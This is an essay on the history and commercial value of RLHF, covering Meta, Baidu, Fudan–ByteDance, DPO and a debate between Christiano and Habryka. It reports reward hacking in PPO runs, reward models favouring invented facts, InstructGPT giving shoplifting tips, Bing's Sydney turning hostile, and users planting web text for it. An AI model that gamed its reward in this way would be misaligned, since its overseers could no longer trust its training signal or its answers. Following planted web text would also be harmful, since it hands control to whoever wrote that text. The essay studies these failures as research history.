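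The researchers had also compared several ways to learn from such judgements, using conversations with paid crowdworkers. They tested most of these on small models, including SeeKeR, an earlier Meta model that searches the web. Without feedback, 49% of SeeKeR's replies were good. Generating several replies and using people's good and bad ratings to choose among them raised this to 54%. Fine-tuning on people's corrections to particular steps, such as the search query, raised it to 57%. Adding a method called DIRECTOR to the corrections gave the best result, 59%. DIRECTOR gives the model a second output that predicts, at each token, whether the text is turning out well or badly, and uses this prediction to help choose the next token.

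None of these methods uses reinforcement learning. The full-sized BlenderBot 3 learned from the corrections alone, and 65% of its replies were good, compared with 43% for the underlying model with examples in its prompt.

Shuster and colleagues knew about RLHF but did not use PPO. They cite both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's April 2022 paper as evidence that fine-tuning improves large models. They also kept some of the original pretraining tasks in their fine-tuning, so that the model would not lose its general language skills, and noted that OpenAI had done something similar. That is one of the smaller details in the InstructGPT paper, so they had evidently read it closely.

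Five months may have been too short to change a project already under way. But the group also had its own tradition of learning from feedback. Jason Weston, the last author of the BlenderBot 3 paper, had worked in 2016 on dialogue models that learned from users' written comments, and in 2019 on one that learned from users' reactions. Meta therefore had an earlier programme, as we would expect if the papers only confirmed existing practice, but that programme did not use RLHF. Its researchers had less reason to switch because their own simpler methods were still producing gains.

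### Meta in 2023: Llama 2

Meta's first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, did not use RLHF. Llama 2-Chat, released that July, did, and *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists this as a notable difference between the two generations. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say that fine-tuning the chatbot took several months. Most of that work must therefore have happened after ChatGPT came out, although Meta may have started preparing earlier. In the introduction, they write that pretrained open models could already match closed ones such as GPT-3, but that none could replace products such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

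Much of Meta's method came from published work. Its reward models used the same loss as InstructGPT's, and its PPO stage followed OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries. Anthropic had reported that training a model to be harmless could make it less helpful, so Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

Meta also made changes of its own. Labellers said how much better the preferred reply was, and the researchers added this to the loss as a margin, m:

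loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the labeller sees a bigger difference between the replies. If m is 1 and the reward model scores the preferred reply one point higher, the margin cancels that lead and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

The released data may have helped Meta as much as the written descriptions of the method. While its own labellers were getting started, Meta trained its first reward models on public comparisons, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of conversations. It later kept some of this data in its training set, and trained the final safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. This shows that Meta used what its rivals had published, which a citation alone would not show. The public data mattered much less by the end of the project,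 when Meta had collected over 1.4 million comparisons of its own, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had in 2022.

For most of the project, Meta used a reward model without PPO. The researchers had the largest model write many answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned on it. Touvron and colleagues call this a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it is closer to FeedME, with a reward model in place of the labellers' ratings. Meta added PPO only towards the end of a series of five versions, several months into the work.

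The team ran into several difficulties:

- Much of the example data available from third parties was too poor or too uniform, and the researchers got better results by setting aside millions of examples and using 27,540 from their own vendors.
- The reward model became less accurate as the chatbot changed, so they collected new comparisons every week.
- The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, which they fixed by also training on the best answers from previous versions.
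- Generating text during PPO was about 20 times slower than it should have been until they changed how they stored the model across their machines.

On about 4,000 prompts, human judges preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and rated the two equal 31.5% of the time. The prompts did not include coding or reasoning tasks, where ChatGPT might have done better.

Touvron and colleagues say that many of them preferred supervised data at the start, and that reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. Nathan Lambert, who started Hugging Face's RLHF team, said in Latent Space's *The Origin and Future of RLHF* that their paper reads as if sceptics had written it and been surprised. The recipe had been public for almost three years when the paper came out, but many of the team had not believed that reinforcement learning would work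 better than collecting more good examples. They say that trying it changed their minds, but they do not say whether ChatGPT was the reason they tried it.

### Chinese developers and open-source tools

Baidu named RLHF as one of the techniques behind Ernie Bot when it presented the chatbot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The announcement does not show where Baidu's engineers learned the method or when they began using it.

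Four months later, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reported experiments by Fudan University's language group and researchers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The team cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers as proof that RLHF works and used the loss from OpenAI's 2020 paper. They trained their English reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons and hired professional annotators to make 39,000 comparisons in Chinese. This was research on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it does not show that ByteDance was using RLHF in a product.

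*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes how the developers of ChatGLM, another Chinese chatbot, used the method. It cites the InstructGPT paper, along with later work such as direct preference optimization and trlX, an open-source RLHF library. By 2024 a team could have learned most of what it needed from later work and cited the InstructGPT paper only as the standard reference.

Many people in China and elsewhere probably became interested in RLHF because of ChatGPT and then learned the method from the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had made this easy by announcing that ChatGPT was a sibling of InstructGPT. *AIGC In China* (2023), a survey of generative AI in the country, attributes ChatGPT's success to RLHF combined with GPT-3, then relies on the InstructGPT paper to explain how RLHF works.

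The open-source tools started earlier. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, date the popular library TRL to 2020. That gave outsiders a public tool about a year after OpenAI's 2019 code release, though they could have been using it with other kinds of reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes another library, trlX, to CarperAI. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the trlX paper as a 2023 conference paper, but groups often share a library long before they publish a paper, so trlX may well be older than ChatGPT.

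Some developers are missing from a record of RLHF because they chose another form of preference-based fine-tuning. According to Huang and colleagues, developers used direct preference optimization for Zephyr, Tulu and Mixtral in 2023. These projects still depended on the idea of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, so counting only developers who used reinforcement learning underestimates how many the earlier work influenced.

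### How long adoption took

The table counts calendar months from OpenAI's paper of September 2020, the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Developer or tool | First documented use | Months after 2020 paper | Months after InstructGPT paper | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 2020 | 3 at most | Earlier | Earlier |
| Baidu, Ernie Bot | March 2023 | 30 | 12 | 4 |
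| Meta, Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 34 | 16 | 8 |
| Fudan University and ByteDance, research models | July 2023 | 34 | 16 | 8 |
| trlX | By December 2023 | 39 at most | 21 at most | 13 at most |
| ChatGLM | By April 2024 | 43 at most | 25 at most | 17 at most |

The four developers that trained chatbots all first documented their use of RLHF after ChatGPT's release. DeepMind and Anthropic published their own versions of the method 18 and 19 months after the 2020 paper, respectively. Developers that had no one from the early projects took at least 30 months.

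This makes it unlikely that only the lack of a recipe had held other developers back. A detailed one had been available since September 2020. Few companies had a language model good enough to be worth fine-tuning in 2020, which explains part of the delay. But by the summer of 2022, Meta had such a model, a chatbot, and access to the InstructGPT paper, and it still used simpler methods.

ChatGPT's success is the explanation that best fits the dates. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) likewise describes its release as the start of a race among laboratories and companies. The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because researchers published far more about chatbots of every kind in 2023, so the first documented uses of many techniques would probably fall in that year anyway. A company might also have used RLHF privately throughout 2022 and mentioned it only once customers and investors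 had heard of it, which would make it look just like a company that started after ChatGPT. The timing is especially hard to interpret for Baidu, which announced its chatbot so soon after ChatGPT's release that some of the work may already have been under way.

The InstructGPT paper could have persuaded more companies by itself, given more time. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post written soon after the paper, predicted that it would be "a big deal". The writer thought that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because a small InstructGPT model had matched the full-sized GPT-3. The commercial argument was public in early 2022, and some companies might have acted on it by 2023 even without ChatGPT.

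### Rebuilding the 2020 system

A developer that decided to use RLHF still had to make it work. The best way to judge how much the papers left out is to look at an attempt to follow them by people with no connection to the original team.

Huang and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, the research institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase, tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit summaries. They published in March 2024, three and a half years after the original, and described their work as the first open reproduction of how the method's results improve with the size of the model. They chose summaries over InstructGPT because summaries are short and easier to judge, so they could train and test many versions quickly. They did not need labellers, because OpenAI had released its comparisons.

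Their paper lists more than 20 details that affect whether the method works, many of them very ordinary. For example, programmers often use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. If they do that here, training ignores the token and the model never learns to stop writing. Dropout, another common setting, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It has to be off for PPO because it changes the model's probabilities from one calculation to the next, and the KL penalty depends on comparing those probabilities.

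The team had to infer some of what OpenAI had done. The 2020 paper reports training PPO on a million samples, but the dataset has only 116,722 Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had gone through the posts about eight and a half times. They also noticed that the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended properly and within the length limit. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the token that ends a summary, so an unfinished summary has no valid score. They suspected that OpenAI had given every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, as it had in its 2019 work, so they did the same.

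They could find other details in OpenAI's code. For instance, the code corrects a small mistake in the paper about the random numbers used to initialize the reward model. The code was incomplete, but developers with only the papers would have had to make more guesses and spend more time testing them.

The reproduction succeeded with larger models. Huang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each. GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, rated summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model above human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This doesn't show that the team matched OpenAI's skill, because both winning sizes were at least twice as large as OpenAI's model, and the team had better pretrained models and hardware than OpenAI had in 2020.

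Two of the four training runs with the smallest model failed. They scored higher under the training formula than the runs that worked, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run words together without spaces. The same code and settings could produce either a good summariser or a useless one, depending on the random seed. An outside team whose first run failed like this in 2021 might easily have concluded that the method did not work.

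### Why plain PPO failed at Fudan

Zheng and colleagues had similar trouble with a chatbot. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising and the usual measures of training looked healthy, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 rated the answers any better. The model had learned to repeat patterns that the reward model scored highly, including longer answers.

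OpenAI had warned about this in 2020, but the Fudan team still had to work out how to detect it in time. They found that they had to ignore the reward and instead watch how long the answers were, how predictable the wording had become and how far the model had moved from the original model. Sudden changes in these were a sign that training was going wrong.

The reward model was hard to judge as well. After 200 training steps, it predicted people's choices about as accurately as it did after 1,000, but PPO gave poor results with the earlier version. In some of the worst cases, the final Chinese reward model gave higher scores to long answers with invented facts, and the final English one gave low scores to honest admissions of ignorance.

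The team then tested many published ways to steady PPO. Rescaling the rewards and cutting off extreme values helped for a while, but the same warning signs returned, which suggested that the model would still fail if training went on longer. Only two of the methods for limiting how far the model could change kept training stable for a long time: the KL penalty and a term that discourages the model from becoming too certain of its next word. The team combined the techniques that helped into a version of PPO called PPO-max.

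OpenAI's papers had included the KL penalty since 2019. The Fudan team still had to find out how much the results depended on it and which of the other published tricks they could ignore, because a paper can list every setting without showing which ones will ruin the results if they are wrong.

Zheng and colleagues reported that their models were comparable to ChatGPT in alignment, by which they mainly meant helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a much narrower claim than matching ChatGPT in general ability. They also wrote that the cost of trial and error was keeping other researchers from attempting RLHF, and they released their code and reward models to help.

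These reproductions suggest that a capable team could get RLHF working from the papers, especially with OpenAI's or Anthropic's data, but only if it had time for failed attempts. Meta had the resources to keep trying. A small company or a university group could have to settle for supervised fine-tuning because of the details missing from the papers.

### Code, contractors and new staff

Shared code gradually reduced this advantage. Once a team had published a working version of PPO for language models, the next team could copy choices that had taken months to find. A developer starting in 2024 had TRL, trlX and the code from both reproductions, and might never have needed to work from OpenAI's papers.

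Know-how may also have spread through labelling companies. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors produced models of markedly different quality, so some vendors evidently knew how to do the work better than others. A firm like Scale, which worked for OpenAI, could improve its instructions, training and quality checks on one laboratory's project and then offer those improvements to another without revealing anything confidential. Competitors could plausibly have bought unpublished know-how this way, but there is little public evidence that they did, because contractors rarely discuss their customers and developers have no reason to advertise what they learned from a rival's supplier.

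Hiring is easier to check, at least roughly, by comparing author lists. Nobody listed on the Llama 2 paper had co-written any of OpenAI's five papers on RLHF. Four of its authors had worked on BlenderBot 3, so Meta could draw on its own earlier experience with chatbots and feedback. The lack of overlap with OpenAI's papers sets Meta apart from DeepMind and Anthropic, and makes its case the best evidence that a large company could build a competitive RLHF chatbot from published work, purchased labels and its own engineers. But someone who had learned the method at OpenAI without writing a paper on it could have joined Meta, and a former OpenAI researcher could have advised Meta without becoming an author.

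Lambert, a reinforcement learning specialist from outside these laboratories, started Hugging Face's RLHF team. He had previously studied robotics at Berkeley and interned at Meta and DeepMind. He told Latent Space that major companies without an RLHF team were realising they needed one, while open and academic groups had little work on the same scale. By then he had worked on the method long enough to teach it, but he said he still did not know exactly how to make ChatGPT.

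## How much the reinforcement learning step added

A developer that never tried PPO, or could not get it to work, could still fine-tune a model on good written answers. If that would have produced an equally useful assistant, competitors gained little of commercial value from the RLHF papers, and it hardly matters which laboratory had the method first.

A company can use human comparisons without reinforcement learning, so human preferences may still have been necessary even if an experiment shows that PPO was not.

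### What InstructGPT gained at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues compared the original GPT-3, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, a supervised model and the full RLHF model. To give the prompted version a fair chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing prompts, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. Labellers liked the RLHF model best, followed by the supervised model, prompted GPT-3 and the original GPT-3.

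The paper's best-known result is that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. This suggests that fine-tuning on human data was more useful to OpenAI's customers than a very large increase in scale. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written answers and how much from the reinforcement learning.

The comparison with the supervised model is more useful. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73% of the time and plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The formula that reward models use converts these win rates into score gaps of about 1.0 and 1.7 points respectively, so the reinforcement learning step would account for nearly 60% of the total improvement over GPT-3.

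That estimate is probably a little high. InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, a gap of 0.9 points, which would place prompted GPT-3 slightly above the supervised model, but the labellers ranked the supervised model higher. If the supervised model was at least as good as prompted GPT-3, the reinforcement learning step added at most 0.9 of the 1.7 points, or about half. Ouyang and colleagues don't make this calculation, and their percentages have margins of error of two to four percentage points, but "about half" is a reasonable reading of their results.

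Their supervised model could also have been better. Only 1,430 of its 12,725 training prompts came from customers, and many of the others were variations on a single instruction. The written answers were short, with half of those for labellers' own prompts no longer than 18 tokens, roughly a sentence. The reward model was trained on more than 26,000 prompts from customers, and the test used customers' prompts as well, so part of the gain may have come from more relevant data. However, the team also used the reward model to choose which version of the supervised model to keep, which an outside developer could not have done.

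OpenAI's test of the two kinds of data in its work on novels suggests that spending the same money on written answers would not have fully closed the gap, at least for summaries.

The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer succeeds only if models trained to grade answers rate it both true and informative.

| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
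|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| RLHF | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| RLHF with pretraining updates (InstructGPT) | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

At the largest size, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. The model had apparently learned to avoid falsehoods by saying very little. Reinforcement learning raised the share that were both, although at the smallest size the pretraining updates cancelled most of this gain. OpenAI's announcement gave different figures for the test, but they showed the same pattern. The supervised model did no better than GPT-3, and InstructGPT did about twice as well.

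For the largest model, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but still less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. A competitor that could afford such a model could also afford to run PPO on it, provided it did not need too many attempts.

### The academic alternative

Other researchers had found a way to make models follow instructions without hiring anyone to judge outputs. In 2021, Google released FLAN, and a collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face released T0. Both teams took existing academic datasets for tasks such as classification and translation, added an instruction to every example, and fine-tuned a model on the result. Several groups found that this improved models' performance on tasks they had not been trained for. A competitor could therefore have had an instruction-following model before the InstructGPT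 paper came out, without reading any of OpenAI's work on RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the full-sized GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and the other on about a million from T0. Both performed about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as slightly worse than their own supervised model, but this understates the gap, since the FLAN version won only 30% of comparisons with that model and the T0 version 27%. Against InstructGPT, they won 22% and 21% respectively. More training would probably not have helped, since the reward model's scores for the FLAN version levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

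The academic tasks were a poor match for what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academics favour tasks that a program can mark, which is hard to do for open-ended writing such as short stories.

The test favoured OpenAI because the prompts came from its customers, its labellers judged the answers, and its own models had trained on similar prompts. FLAN and T0 would have looked better on academic tests, but a company that wanted to sell an assistant cared about requests like those from OpenAI's customers. Its best substitute for RLHF was to pay people to write answers to such requests, which would have captured perhaps half of the improvement.

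### Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Another comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold in 2022: text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. Scale tested both soon after text-davinci-003 came out.

The models classified 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. With no examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and did about as well as the older model had with examples. Text-davinci-003 could also write rhyming poems, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do.

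The gain on prompts without examples matters most for a chatbot, because its users ask for what they want, while a programmer can work out a good prompt once and reuse it in an application. On this evidence, PPO, or whatever else had changed, made the model easier to use for people who did not know how to prompt it, and helped skilled users less.

Text-davinci-003's outputs were also about 65% longer than the older model's. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model. Scale judged the extra text usually helpful, but it may also have made the model look better than it was to readers who mistook length for thoroughness.

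Scale was not a neutral judge, since it supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003 and ran the tests on a product it was selling. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of PPO. OpenAI may have used newer or better data for text-davinci-003, which would exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning. Some of the answers that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate may also have come from RLHF models, which would hide some of that benefit. Christiano, who had seen other comparisons of the two models, thought the difference was real but modest.

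### Later evidence for simpler methods

The strongest case for supervised fine-tuning alone was *LIMA*, published in May 2023. Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, and GPT-4's 43%. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. In January 2022, OpenAI had similarly described its own procedure as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had.

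LIMA shows that a small company with a strong pretrained model and well-chosen examples could have made a respectable assistant. It does not show that RLHF would have added nothing, because Zhou and colleagues did not train an RLHF version of the same model. Meta made that kind of comparison with Llama 2, and its researchers came to a different view. They noticed that their supervised model's answers were often as good as those people wrote, so they shifted spending from having people write answers to having them compare the model's answers. By the third RLHF version, the chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. The final version had a smaller lead when judged by GPT-4, which was less likely to favour Meta's model.

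But Meta added PPO only near the end, so the early progress is evidence that human comparisons helped. Only the last step tested reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in the same month as *LIMA*, showed that a developer could use comparisons without PPO at all. It rearranges the exact solution that OpenAI had published in 2019, so that the equation gives an answer's score in terms of the model:

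r(answer) = β · log[π(answer) / π_SFT(answer)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the reward model's loss, and what remains is

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(preferred) / π_SFT(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_SFT(rejected)])

A developer can minimise this loss directly on the language model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that gives two answers equal scores. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones. The model doesn't have to generate text during training, and the developer doesn't have to keep a reward model or value function in memory.

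Direct Preference Optimization removed most of the engineering that other teams had failed at, which makes PPO seem like an implementation detail. But it came six months after ChatGPT, so a competitor in 2021 could not have chosen it. Rafailov and colleagues also derived it from the RLHF objective, so without the earlier papers someone would have had to find another route to it.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training was worthwhile for developers who used a stronger model in place of human labellers. These developers usually fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-3.5, then ran preference training on GPT-4's judgements. The second step often raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points, and developers took this as proof that it worked.

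Sharma and colleagues suspected that the real cause was the better teacher. They trained several openly available models on the same prompts in different ways, then had GPT-4 or Claude compare the models' answers to 805 instructions with text-davinci-003's. Models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well as or better than models that had imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. The set-up should have favoured preference training, because the same model supplied the training judgements and marked the final test. The preference step helped substantially only when the pretrained model was strong and the judge was clearly more capable than the teacher.

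The researchers warn against applying this finding to human feedback, because GPT-4 can write a good answer about as easily as it can judge one, while people find judging much easier. The finding is also a poor guide to 2022 because GPT-4 had itself gone through RLHF, so a developer who imitates it gets some of the benefit second-hand. Once somebody had built a good assistant and let the public use it, others could catch up cheaply by imitating it, but imitation could not have produced the first one.

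### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning has since become more important because developers began using it to reward correct answers, which has little to do with human preferences. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change through published recipes in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, in six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning on answers selected by a reward model, then direct preference optimization. It did not use PPO. Later that year Tülu 3, an openly documented model, added a final stage that rewarded answers that could be checked, such as the result of a sum or a program that has to pass tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training central to its reasoning model R1.

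By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics and programming, and then merging them into a general model. The general model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for its V4 model that April.

Preference training plays a smaller part in these recipes. Olmo 3, from December 2025, still uses direct preference optimization between supervised fine-tuning and training on checkable answers. Lambert and Timbers list no separate preference stage for most of the 2026 models, although developers may well include human preferences in a broader stage, such as the "General RL" that ends the recipe for the Chinese model GLM-5. Nearly all the recent recipes they describe come from developers who release their models openly, and OpenAI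 and Anthropic may train theirs differently.

This history suggests that RLHF had a lasting practical benefit. Laboratories that had used it to train large language models already had much of the software and experience they needed when checkable answers provided a better source of reward. But the history is a poor guide to what RLHF was worth in 2022, before training on checkable answers had taken off.

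### The argument over Sydney

After ChatGPT's release, Habryka and Christiano disagreed about RLHF's commercial value as well as about who would have used it. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead of using RLHF. He accepted that supervised fine-tuning was somewhat worse, but thought the improvement in the underlying model mattered more. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the chatbot made controversial remarks. He considered such remarks the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that written examples give finer control, and that the earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were weak.

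The chatbot Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023 looked like a test of how much reinforcement learning added. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, became hostile towards some users. Habryka believed it had been trained with the best method available short of RLHF, called the result "economically unviable", and thought Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training, the chatbot would keep failing in far worse ways than ChatGPT did.

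Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though both were trained without RLHF. If bad training was the cause, Sydney was well below what supervised fine-tuning could achieve. Habryka found this plausible but was sceptical.

Both sides were guessing how Microsoft had trained the model. Outsiders inferred that Microsoft had not used RLHF from the chatbot's behaviour and from public remarks by Microsoft staff, who discussed classifiers and supervised training at length but did not mention RLHF. The inference is reasonable, since reinforcement learning would have been the hardest part of the work and an odd thing to leave out, but the omission does not prove that Microsoft didn't use it.

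Even if the guess is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI showed Microsoft a model significantly more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft combined it with live information from the web. Some users planted text on web pages for the chatbot to find. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so it did not face this kind of attack. Although Sydney is good evidence that a strong model with careless fine-tuning can embarrass a large company, it is weak evidence about how well careful supervised fine-tuning would have done.

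### Good answers and bad ones

A participant in the same discussion suggested reconciling the two positions this way: RLHF might improve typical answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones, and companies decide whether to launch a chatbot largely by how badly it can behave. Christiano's evidence, such as the small gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, concerned ordinary tasks, while Habryka was worried about people who deliberately tried to make a chatbot misbehave.

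The figures in OpenAI's announcement, which combine results across model sizes, don't fit this pattern well. There is still good reason to expect it, since RLHF, unlike supervised fine-tuning, uses bad answers.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made something up when limited to the text supplied | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
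| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced three quarters of the improvement in appropriateness and nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. The supervised model also made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT, whose rate the paper puts slightly higher still, at 21%. This is probably partly because the supervised model said little. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues found it the least toxic of all the models but also the least liked, and suspected that its answers were very short or degenerate.

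OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the training data, and reinforcement learning made the model more willing to help people with bad intentions. When asked how to shoplift, InstructGPT gave several tips, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. At the largest model size, its toxicity score when prompted to write offensive text was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the supervised model.

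RLHF can reduce bad behaviour if labellers look for it, and in 2022 Anthropic and DeepMind both paid people to provoke their chatbots into it. So the participant's suggestion may be right about RLHF aimed at harmlessness, even though it is wrong about InstructGPT. *LIMA* also gives it some support. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their model, which was trained without RLHF, was less robust than commercial ones, and that a hostile prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak answer.

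Nobody tested a carefully made supervised chatbot and an RLHF chatbot, built on the same model, on a public that was trying to break them. A company deciding whether to launch would have wanted that comparison. Text-davinci-002 came closest on the supervised side, since OpenAI sold it for eight months before its successor appeared, without a scandal like Sydney's. But its users were mostly developers, and OpenAI reviewed their applications before they went live, supplied filters for unsafe text and watched for misuse.

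## Whether publication gave competitors something they lacked

Christiano and Habryka argued first about whether RLHF research had hastened dangerous AI, and then about how much difference ChatGPT's release had made. What competitors gained from the papers is a separate question. Answering each question means imagining a different change to history, and each change would have deprived OpenAI's competitors of something different.

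| What happens differently | What competitors go without | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind does the research | The method, until somebody else develops it | Similar work by other groups; how well simpler training performs |
| They do the research but keep it secret | The papers, code and comparisons, but not the example of ChatGPT | What rivals took from the papers; how hard the method was to reproduce; where researchers moved |
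| They publish, but OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | The public demonstration | What rivals did before and after November 2022 |

Critics mostly discuss a world without the research, and the estimates that Christiano and Habryka exchanged concern a world without ChatGPT's release. A world in which the research was done but kept secret has received much less attention, although comparing against it would isolate the effect of publishing.

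### Would someone else have developed RLHF?

Christiano thinks that somebody was certain to develop RLHF eventually, and that a company that had to wait for it would have lost little because simpler methods work nearly as well. He also presumes that, in general, safety researchers account for only a small share of progress in AI capabilities, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn this presumption, but thinks most critics haven't looked at the details realistically.

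He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But he calls them wild guesses, and they cover only his contribution. Amodei, Irving and others could have carried on without him, so the research as a whole may have had a larger effect.

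Habryka thinks RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck by giving developers more control over what a chatbot says. If rivals could easily have found the same solution, he would expect another laboratory focused on AI capabilities to have used it in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He counted none, because he excluded Anthropic and overlooked DeepMind.

Christiano and Habryka can each use the lack of rivals working on RLHF as evidence. Habryka recalls, though he admits he may be misremembering, that Christiano argued before ChatGPT that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial AI, more people who wanted to build commercial AI would be working on it. On that argument, the lack of interest showed that the method had little commercial value. After ChatGPT, Habryka took the same lack of interest to mean that OpenAI's work had been hard to replace.

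Christiano's best example of someone who would have applied RLHF to language models anyway was John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had been at OpenAI from the beginning. Christiano believed that Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman turned to language models after seeing how well GPT-3 did, and Christiano thought he would then have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and would have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

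*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, recounts that Schulman was then working on WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 that searches the web. He justified the project partly on safety grounds, because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers with safety motives joined him. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. Someone on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to the essay's writer as "WebGPT minus the Web", because the question-and-answer format and the RLHF were already in place and OpenAI only had to leave out the unreliable browsing.

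This supports Christiano's claim that a reinforcement learning expert was independently working towards a chatbot. But Schulman's project began after OpenAI had shown that RLHF worked on language models, and people who had come to work on safety helped him. It is hard to say what he would have built at a company where nobody had done the earlier research.

The 2019 work by Jaques and colleagues and by Böhm and colleagues is better evidence that others would have developed the method anyway, because neither group worked on OpenAI's language project. But both published two years after the 2017 paper and may have taken some encouragement from it. Neither group was training a model as large as GPT-3.

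*What just happened?* sides with Habryka and objects more generally to the argument from inevitability. It argues that the people most likely to have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not were also researchers who said safety motivated them, and that they too were telling themselves someone else would do it anyway. If several groups all reason like this, each can be right about the others, and the technology arrives sooner than if they had all held back.

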